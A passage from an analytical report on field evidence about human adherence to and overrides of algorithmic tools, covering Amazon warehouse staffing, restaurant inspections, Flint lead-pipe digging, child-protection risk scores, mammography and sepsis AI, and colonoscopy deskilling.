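The algorithm increased revenue in a simulation but not in the field experiment, because workers on average did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers mainly blamed the extra work, according to an earlier HKUST summary (2022). Indifference to sales does not seem to be the reason, since they had a financial incentive to sell more.

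These were therefore largely complexity-based overrides. The simulation left out the work of changing a machine's contents, but a worker has to bring the new drinks and rearrange the columns. If the worker's bonus from higher sales is small, ignoring the advice may be sensible for the worker even when it is a loss for the company.

Kawaguchi also found that workers avoided following the advice at the busiest machines, where a better choice of drinks could affect sales the most. A simple adherence rate counts every machine equally, so it can overstate the advice's influence.

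The workers became somewhat more willing to follow the algorithm when Kawaguchi built their own forecasts into it. They may have trusted it more because it took account of their knowledge. Or the advice may have moved closer to what they already intended to do, in which case following it would have changed less of what the machines stocked.

Willingness to follow the advice also varied from worker to worker and from machine to machine, but those comparisons were not experimental. In Kawaguchi's 2019 abstract, unpredictable sales are associated with greater willingness, while in HKUST's 2023 summary they are associated with less. This evidence is not a sound basis for deciding where to introduce such a tool.

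### Amazon's projected savings

Companies often report savings that nobody has yet measured. In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents about software that Amazon is testing in its warehouses. According to a summary in the newsletter Shopifreaks, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the tool checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who should move to a busier area. According to projections in the documents, it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year.

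Amazon says these figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, not real productivity. The two numbers work out to a saving of about $28 an hour, so the $193 million may be the projected hours multiplied by the cost of labour. If so, the dollar figure is not separate evidence that the tool saves money.

The difference between a projection and a result can be large, as the other rollouts show:

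| Software | Modelled result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine distribution in Sierra Leone | 98% less unmet demand than with the spreadsheet | Consumption up by an estimated 19% |
| Vending machines in Tokyo | Higher revenue | No increase in revenue |
| Amazon's staffing tool | Nearly 7 million hours and $193 million saved a year, which Amazon disputes | No figure reported |

The two Sierra Leone results are compatible. If patients had been receiving 84 of every 100 packs they needed, supplying the other 16 would raise consumption by 19%. But a reader who saw only the 98% might expect a far larger change in what patients received. The vending machine model was wrong about revenue because it left out the workers' response, and a similar omission could affect any projection for Amazon.

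### Amazon's managers and their overrides

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some Amazon managers were overriding or evading the staffing software. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), they complained that the software recommended fewer staff after a brief lull in packages or pulled workers away from urgent areas. One manager doubted that it could distinguish between a tall, heavy worker and a small 67-year-old one for a physically demanding task.

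If these accounts are accurate, many of the overrides were based on information the software didn't have. A manager on the warehouse floor can see why packages have stopped arriving and whether they are about to start again. Some of this information would be easy to add to the software, for example a signal that a delivery is late, but a worker's strengths are harder to record and more sensitive.

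According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, some managers overrode the software for a different reason: they wanted to keep more workers in their own areas to protect productivity there. Amazon's documents also described overstaffing and manual changes to time records that hid hours. A manager protecting their own area may understand a recommendation and be able to follow it, but have a different goal from the one the software was designed for. Sun and colleagues' two categories do not fit this case well. Better data or simpler instructions would not help much, but judging managers on the whole building's performance might.

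Amazon's planning documents list strict enforcement as the goal for 2026 and fewer manual interventions as one measure of success. That measure would improve even if managers stopped making overrides that prevented delays. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also reports that Amazon plans stricter controls.

Amazon says the report's premise is wrong. It says it is testing the tools at a small number of US warehouses, that managers remain in charge, and that the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot. It also says their comments do not describe the current software. Since these accounts rely on selected documents and messages, they cannot show how common the overrides were or how often the managers were right.

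The accounts also do not show any effect on safety. Staffing can affect safety, because moving someone to heavy lifting may cause an injury, but the accounts cover hours, costs and the flow of packages. They are useful mainly as examples of why people override software.

According to one of the internal documents, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly true, because nobody can see what an overridden recommendation would have achieved, but enforcing every recommendation would make it equally impossible to see what the managers would have achieved. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, let managers override them on the rest, and compare the results, including injuries.

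## Trials and natural experiments in field work

A bad override in a warehouse mostly wastes time or money. People who drive trucks, inspect restaurants, dig up water pipes or decide which families to visit make similar choices, but their mistakes can leave someone injured or poisoned. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to a natural experiment created when a city stopped using its software for a year.

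### Drivers, warning lights and supervisors

Road crashes cause about a quarter of deaths from injury at work in the United States. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, tested a device that senses harsh braking and swerving and films both the road and the driver. They fitted it to 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to two companies, a convenience-store delivery company and an oil and gas services company.

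A light on the device flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. During the coaching period, supervisors also watched clips of risky driving with the driver, ideally in the same week. Some sites had the lights alone first and then lights with coaching, others had the reverse, and a control group had neither. To measure the effect, trained observers employed by the device's supplier reviewed one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day, for a total of nearly 60,000 usable clips.

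| Share of clips | Before | Coaching and lights | After feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risky driving, sites with feedback | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Serious risky driving, control sites | 12.6% | 9.8% (no feedback) | 10.6% |
| No seat belt, sites with feedback | 21.3% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| No seat belt, control sites | 31.2% | 40.1% (no feedback) | 25.3% |

Lights alone made no clear difference to serious risky driving compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.51 to 1.43). With coaching added, the odds ratio was 0.52 (interval 0.33 to 0.82). In the raw counts, the odds of risky driving fell by 46% with coaching and by 24% in the control group, which suggests a smaller benefit (odds ratio about 0.72). Both calculations favour coaching, but a company that relies on the published figure may expect too large a benefit.

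The lights responded only to the vehicle's movement, so they couldn't warn a driver about phone use or an unfastened seat belt, both of which a supervisor could see in the clip. Supervisors also gave drivers a reason to change, much as Penda's coaching did for its clinicians. Because coaching always came with the lights, the study can't show whether the lights added anything to the effect of coaching.

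The trucking company did not assign its sites at random, and the researchers had to discard 16% of clips because something blocked a camera. They also did not count crashes. In its summary, the study's sponsor, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often. The speed of feedback may also matter, since coaching worked better within a week of the incident in a Virginia Tech study reported in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022).

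### Inspectors who preferred their own choices

Restaurant inspectors in one large US city reached only 40% of the places they were supposed to visit, so it mattered which ones they chose. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the city's attempt in early 2016 to improve those choices.

Each inspector received a list that mixed three sets of restaurants in random order. One set contained the inspector's own top choices. Another contained the restaurants with the most violations, on average, at past inspections. A machine-learning model chose the rest, using past inspections, reviews and other data from Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list but let them depart from it. It told them that the restaurants they had not picked themselves came from data, but did not mention algorithms.

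The city scores each violation from one point, for something like a building defect, to five, for something like poor refrigeration. The results below cover restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
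| At least two methods | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the study was too small to rule out a large difference. Restaurants that at least two methods picked were the worst, but inspectors visited fewer than a third of them.

These averages give a rough estimate of how many points the inspectors missed by choosing which restaurants to visit. They found about 2,600 points in their 280 visits to these restaurants. In the same number of visits, they would have found about 2,900 if they had followed the random order of the list, and about 3,600 if they had visited only restaurants that an algorithm had picked. These estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the similar ones they visited, which nobody checked. The inspectors may have skipped the cleaner restaurants among the algorithms' picks, but they did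 not favour those the algorithms ranked highest.

Inspectors most often said they departed from the list because it ignored distance, but an algorithm's pick was often nearer than the restaurant they drove to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors chose restaurants with more overdue inspections, more serious violations or more customers. The inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as suspecting older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. Restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks.

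The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, is slightly more favourable to the inspectors. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but that this did not improve the outcomes.

There are good reasons not to follow such rankings blindly. A restaurant may have a bad record because a strict inspector used to visit it. Restaurants may also relax if they learn that a clean record keeps inspectors away. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed other departments, and one manager pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, which software might not take into account. The pilot city continued to explore targeting for a few years, then went back to its old system.

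### The search for lead pipes in Flint

In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the lead pipes between the mains and homes, and lead got into the drinking water. The city then had to replace the pipes, but its records, including more than 100,000 handwritten cards, were often wrong about which homes had lead pipes.

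In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe the model they built to help a pipe replacement programme. It estimates the chance that a home has a hazardous pipe, mainly from the home's age, value and location. Hazardous pipes include galvanised steel as well as lead, and the programme replaced both.

The model needed a representative sample of homes to learn from. Early crews dug only where they expected lead and found it at 165 of 171 homes, so a model trained on those digs alone would have predicted lead almost everywhere. The researchers arranged cheaper inspections with a hydrovac, a truck that exposes a pipe with a water jet and a vacuum hose for as little as $250. Their method sends the hydrovac to homes where the result will improve the model most, sends replacement crews to homes with the highest estimated risk, and updates the model with every result.

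By September 2017, 81% of replacement visits had found a hazardous pipe, compared with 98% in a simulation that followed the researchers' method throughout. Not all of the 81% can be credited to the model. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that they had less influence over the choice of homes for replacement, which was politically sensitive, than over the hydrovac inspections.

The city hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the programme from 2018, and AECOM did not use the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews replaced pipes at 6,228 of the 8,833 homes they checked through 2017 (about 70%), but found lead at 1,567 of the 10,531 they checked in 2018 (15%).

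The mayor wanted crews to work in every ward and at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and not theirs. She also stopped the hydrovac inspections after they missed some lead. The old and new teams did not overlap during the handover, and AECOM's project manager did not answer five emails from one of the model's developers. The manager said the firm had received only a map of likely areas, while the developer said his team had offered a score for every address.

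Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, calculate what such a change costs. If r is the share of digs that find a hazardous pipe, a replacement costs $5,000 and a fruitless dig costs $3,000, then:

cost per hazardous pipe replaced = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

This is $5,750 at a hit rate of 80% and $22,000 at 15%. The actual cost in 2018 was lower than $22,000 because crews made some of that year's checks with the cheaper hydrovac.

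The two years are not directly comparable, because the first team worked where lead was most concentrated, leaving later crews fewer easy finds, and because the city turned out to have less lead than early estimates suggested. Comparing neighbourhoods within 2018 avoids most of this problem. Between January and August, crews found lead at 156 of 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and at 46 of 1,220 in the Second. Webb and colleagues report that crews made 1,565 digs that year in the five most heavily excavated voting precincts, where the model had predicted hit rates of 5% to 35%, but only 74 in the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, 84% to 93%. Plenty of lead remained, and the model had identified the right areas. According to an analysis submitted to a court and reported by Water Online (2019), the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random.

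The city's reasons were understandable. Officials had already failed to protect residents from unsafe water, and AECOM's project manager doubted that residents would trust a computer model to tell them their pipes were safe. The 46 Second Ward households with lead pipes would have been right to distrust it. But by spreading the work evenly across the wards, the city gave the least attention to the ward with the most lead.

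In February 2019 the city settled with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued it. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, crews had to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous pipes. Webb and colleagues, who built the model and so are not neutral judges of it, report that the hit rate then returned almost to its earlier level.

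The work ended in June 2025, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Crews replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes and restored more than 28,000 properties, according to NRDC's *Flint Finishes Lead Pipe Replacement in Historic Milestone*, so the city still dug at many homes without lead. When a programme checks nearly every home, a good ranking saves fewer digs than the formula implies, but it helps crews remove the lead sooner. The lost year may have mattered more than the money to families with lead pipes.

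### Which families to investigate

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families.

The county gave these teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Software calculates the score mainly from the family's past contact with the agency. If one child later enters foster care and another does not, the first has the higher score about 76% of the time. The score does not include the new allegation, which the team hears in full before looking up the score.

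For 17 months, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden. The trial included 4,681 children, and teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to see which children came to harm.

The main measure combines six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, exposure to drugs and confirmed maltreatment. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had the score (P = 0.046), and all six kinds of visit were less frequent. Injury visits fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but chance could explain that difference (P = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance but not the way of combining them, so the combined result is encouraging but not conclusive.

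Surprisingly, teams with the tool did not investigate more families or favour children with high scores, so measuring only how closely decisions followed the score would have shown no effect. But among children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was somewhat lower with the tool, which suggests that teams became better at recognising low-risk cases. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

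One possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which mentioned custody, siblings and whether a problem was new more often when the score was available. Looking up a family's history takes time, so the score may have left teams more time to ask what had changed. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

The trial did not test software deciding alone, because state law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the software. Under plausible assumptions, teams with the tool did slightly better than this estimate, but chance could explain the difference. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the tool helped the teams than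 that they did better than the software would have done alone.

An earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined whether staff can recognise wrong scores from a similar tool, used to screen calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. These errors occurred in real cases and were not planted by researchers. The Colorado study complements this finding by suggesting that children can benefit when staff use scores without automatically following them.

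### The dispute over fairness

Critics object that these tools learn from an agency's past decisions rather than directly from harm to children. The Colorado score predicts foster care, which the agency decides. If workers used to remove children more readily from poor or Black families, the software may learn to rate those families as riskier. The developers left race out of the data, but this does not solve the problem, because the number of past reports about a family can carry the same bias. Grimon and Mills note that such concerns have led some US states to hold back from using algorithms.

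One reply is to check the scores against outcomes the agency doesn't control. In the Colorado study, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits involving harm, and the pattern was similar across racial, income and other groups. The score therefore reflects more than the agency's own habits. Hospital records aren't perfectly neutral either, because some families seek care more readily than others and doctors may suspect some parents sooner.

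Supporters also argue that people's unaided decisions can be unfair. Without the tool, teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children with similar scores. Among children with below-average risk scores, the gap was 60 percentage points, and it largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in that comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

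The tool also seemed to narrow the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others by half or more, but chance could explain these changes. An earlier draft of the study reported a highly significant result, which the researchers now attribute to an error in how a statistics program handled the data.

Keeping people in charge may make the system fairer. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating only the highest-scoring children would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams chose on their own. They found no matching gain in safety for those children.

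Equal investigation rates would not settle the argument, because an investigation can protect a child but can also frighten an innocent family. A fall in investigations of Black families is an improvement only if it does not leave more children in danger. The researchers found no sign of increased danger among low-scoring Black children, but had too few cases to rule it out.

Families may also find a score hard to challenge. The teams received no explanation of why a score was high, and the developers agreed with the county not to disclose which information the final model uses.

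### When departing from the tool helps

The child-protection teams had information from the new allegation that the software lacked. A high score for a family with a long record is little help in judging whether a bruise reported yesterday needs a visit. Restaurant inspectors could also have known something the records lacked, such as a new owner or a broken freezer, but their choices seem to have rested on general beliefs about kinds of restaurant. Such beliefs can be tested against past records, which in this case were a better guide than the inspectors' beliefs.

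Flint's officials wanted to treat neighbourhoods equally and give every resident certainty. They did not claim to know better than the model where the lead was, so better predictions could not have resolved the disagreement. Digging first at the homes most likely to have lead and checking the others afterwards could have, because it would have served both aims. The 2019 agreement required roughly that.

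Some overrides are also cheap to test before they do much damage. Fifty hydrovac inspections in Flint's Second Ward would have cost at most $15,000 and found about two lead pipes, which would have been enough reason to send most of the crews elsewhere. Child-protection teams have no such quick test. When they wrongly decide against a visit, they may hear nothing until someone reports the child again, and an injury may appear only in hospital records they do not see.

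## Observation of medical tools in routine use

When hospitals use a tool every day, their records soon cover far more patients than a trial can enrol. If a tool seriously harmed one patient in 20,000, the Kenyan trial that followed patients would probably have included no such case, because it had about 4,700 patients in the group with AI Consult. A programme that used the tool for 260,000 people would include about 13 cases.

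Routine use can also reveal problems that appear only when the patients or the software change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services but needed new thresholds when 12 sites ran it on current patients. GE HealthCare's *I reviewed 160 healthcare AI papers* mentions a routine update to mammography software that raised the number of women recalled.

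Without random assignment, staff may use the tool for easier cases, or a hospital may introduce the tool while hiring more nurses. A larger sample does not correct for these differences and can make a wrong estimate look more precise.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Germany's breast screening programme, like Sweden's, has two radiologists read each mammogram. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

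The software, Vara MG, tagged about 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images unaided. If they saw nothing wrong, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

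During the study, the researchers learned that the choice of viewer sometimes depended on how the AI had classified the examination. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once. The control group therefore received more than its share of suspicious examinations, which made the AI group's detection rate look too low.

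Eisemann and colleagues abandoned their original analysis and used overlap weighting. They estimated the probability p that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI for an examination with a given tag. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − p and each one in the control group by p. If a pair used the AI for 90 of 100 examinations tagged as normal, those 90 have a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the other 10 have a total weight of 10 × 0.9 = 9. The pair's examinations with that tag therefore have the same total weight in both groups.

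| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with the AI (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were 2.5% lower (interval from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The recall result depends heavily on the weighting, because unweighted recalls were clearly higher with the AI. The AI group had more examinations tagged as normal, which should have lowered its unweighted recall rate, so the increase probably reflects which radiologists used the AI most.

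Unweighted counts also support the finding on detection. Radiologists changed their reading after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted difference of 1.0. However, the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

The "normal" tag could do harm if radiologists trusted it too much. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations with this tag in the AI group and in 25 of 107,164 in the control group, so the AI group's rate was just over half the control group's. Less careful reading could explain the difference, but the groups were not comparable, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with this tag.

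PRAIM supports the randomised evidence that radiologists find more cancer with AI. The increase in MASAI was 29%, with a confidence interval that overlaps PRAIM's. According to GE HealthCare, a US study of 579,583 women called ASSURE found an increase of 21.6%. But two radiologists still read each examination in PRAIM, so it does not directly test MASAI's other result, that most examinations need only one reader.

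In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers found per 1,000 women in PRAIM, a larger share than in MASAI, so needless treatment is a greater concern. The 2025 paper was also published too early to include interval cancers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

### Sepsis warnings: poor accuracy and fewer deaths

Observational studies of sepsis warnings seem to contradict each other. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means the model has a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, compared with 50% for guessing.

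Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, and that its analysis was not wrong. Later studies mostly supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled value of 0.65 for more than 900,000 patients.

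The sepsis model may have detected clinicians' suspicions more than the illness itself. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a physician had already begun treatment (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's performance was 87% overall, but 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

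Studies of two other tools reported fewer deaths. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use in hospitals. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), patients in that study had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

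There is no direct contradiction, because the Epic study measured a different model's accuracy and did not measure whether patients survived. But the TREWS comparison has a weakness of its own. Clinicians are likely to respond faster to patients with obvious sepsis than to those with confusing symptoms, and the second group may be more likely to die however quickly anyone responds. In this invented example, a prompt response has no effect at all:

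| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 50 of 500 died (10%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 70 of 600 died (11.7%) |
| Slow or no response | 10 of 100 died (10%) | 60 of 300 died (20%) | 70 of 400 died (17.5%) |

Mortality is a third lower among patients whose alerts got a prompt response, although the response saved nobody. Patients who die soon after the alert may also be counted in the slow-response group because nobody had time to answer. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but the record may not show how confusing a case was. The bias can also make prompt responses look less effective than they are if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

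### Before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues avoided that comparison by including all patients with sepsis, whether or not anyone had answered an alert. They studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% in the 705 days before the alerts began and 9.5% in the 145 days after.

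The researchers report a larger reduction, of 1.9 percentage points, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% (interval 9.8% to 13.0%) without the tool. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The change was significant at only one of the two sites, and the researchers had no similar department without the tool for comparison over the same months.

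The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early tests and treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. If those rates apply to all 1,152 patients in the later period, about 58 more received this care than predicted. The researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived. That is a surprisingly large effect on survival for such a small change in measured care, as in the randomised SCREEN trial.

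A warning can also change who counts as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that the usual research definition relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. If staff start ordering these for milder cases, the death rate among "sepsis patients" falls even if no lives are saved. In San Diego, the number of patients who met the definition rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. This is another reason to doubt the size of the benefit, but it doesn't show that COMPOSER failed. The later period included winter, when the departments may have had more sick patients, and recorded severity was similar in both periods.

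Reviews have the same problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling can't remove a bias that many of the studies share. The US health research agency AHRQ found 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis prediction and recognition with no separate comparison group. SCREEN is better evidence that such alerts can save lives, though it did not test these models.

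### How Epic's model has changed

The 2021 results are for a model that Epic replaced with a second version in 2022. Hospitals can tune the new version on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82–0.92 for the new version and 0.65–0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged developed sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

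The new version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out. The study also did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospitals record different things as a response to an alert, so the rates below are not directly comparable.

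| Tool | What counts as a response | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, one health system in 2023 | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |
| TREWS, five hospitals | A clinician entered an evaluation | 89% |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments | A nurse acknowledged the alert | About 94% |
| Vara MG's safety net, Germany | The radiologist changed their reading | 48% |

Clinicians sometimes respond to false alerts, and they can be right to dismiss an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. German radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women concerned had cancer.

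COMPOSER's high response rate may be partly due to each nurse receiving fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses said they would notify a physician at once in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS, because nurses are more likely to call a physician about an obvious infection.

Requiring a response to each prediction may also matter. GE HealthCare describes a randomised trial at the University of Virginia in which bedside screens displayed accurate predictions that patients would get worse. Outcomes did not improve, which GE HealthCare attributes to the lack of any required response.

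Designers have several ways to reduce unnecessary alerts:

- **Make no prediction for unfamiliar patients.** COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" if it differs too much from those in its training data, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. Boussina and colleagues put the resulting reduction in false alarms at 75%.
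- **Wait for a second sign.** After feedback from clinicians, one hospital's version of TREWS held back its alert until the patient showed a sign of organ failure. This avoids some false alarms but may delay a true one.
- **Stay silent when the person has already noticed.** The German safety net covered 3,959 examinations in the AI group but displayed an alert for only 2,233, because it appeared only when a radiologist using the AI viewer had seen nothing suspicious.
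- **Suppress repeats.** Epic's new version calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold could trigger 32 alerts in eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing further alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total.

Suppressing repeats does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Without silencing, staff using Epic's new version would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could check the alerts, or a team could review them in a meeting, before anyone starts treatment.

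### Detection after doctors get used to AI

Routine use can also change how well people work without the tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to find growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

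The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

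The most serious objection is that other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have examined them faster. The researchers had no data on how long the examinations took, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

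The detection rate was also lower than before on days when the AI was on, at 25.3%, though chance could explain that difference. A change in patients would lower the rate whether the AI was on or off. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

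If the loss is real, it may also explain part of the benefit reported in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. On the Polish figures, a trial that began after the AI arrived would show detection rising from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it, although the rate was 28.4% before doctors had the AI.

In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

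| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

These results do not rule out a moderate loss, and the interval for experienced doctors overlaps the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors also had no AI in the last period, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the danger is greatest when a hospital that routinely uses AI suddenly has to work without it.

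A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI stayed steady over three years in which they also used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

Some physicians do not see any such loss as a reason to give up AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may look less hard for growths because they are focusing more on other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if doctors can no longer manage when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend that hospitals record detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In a reply published with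 the letter, Budzyń and colleagues say their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

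## Economic evaluations and the calculation of return

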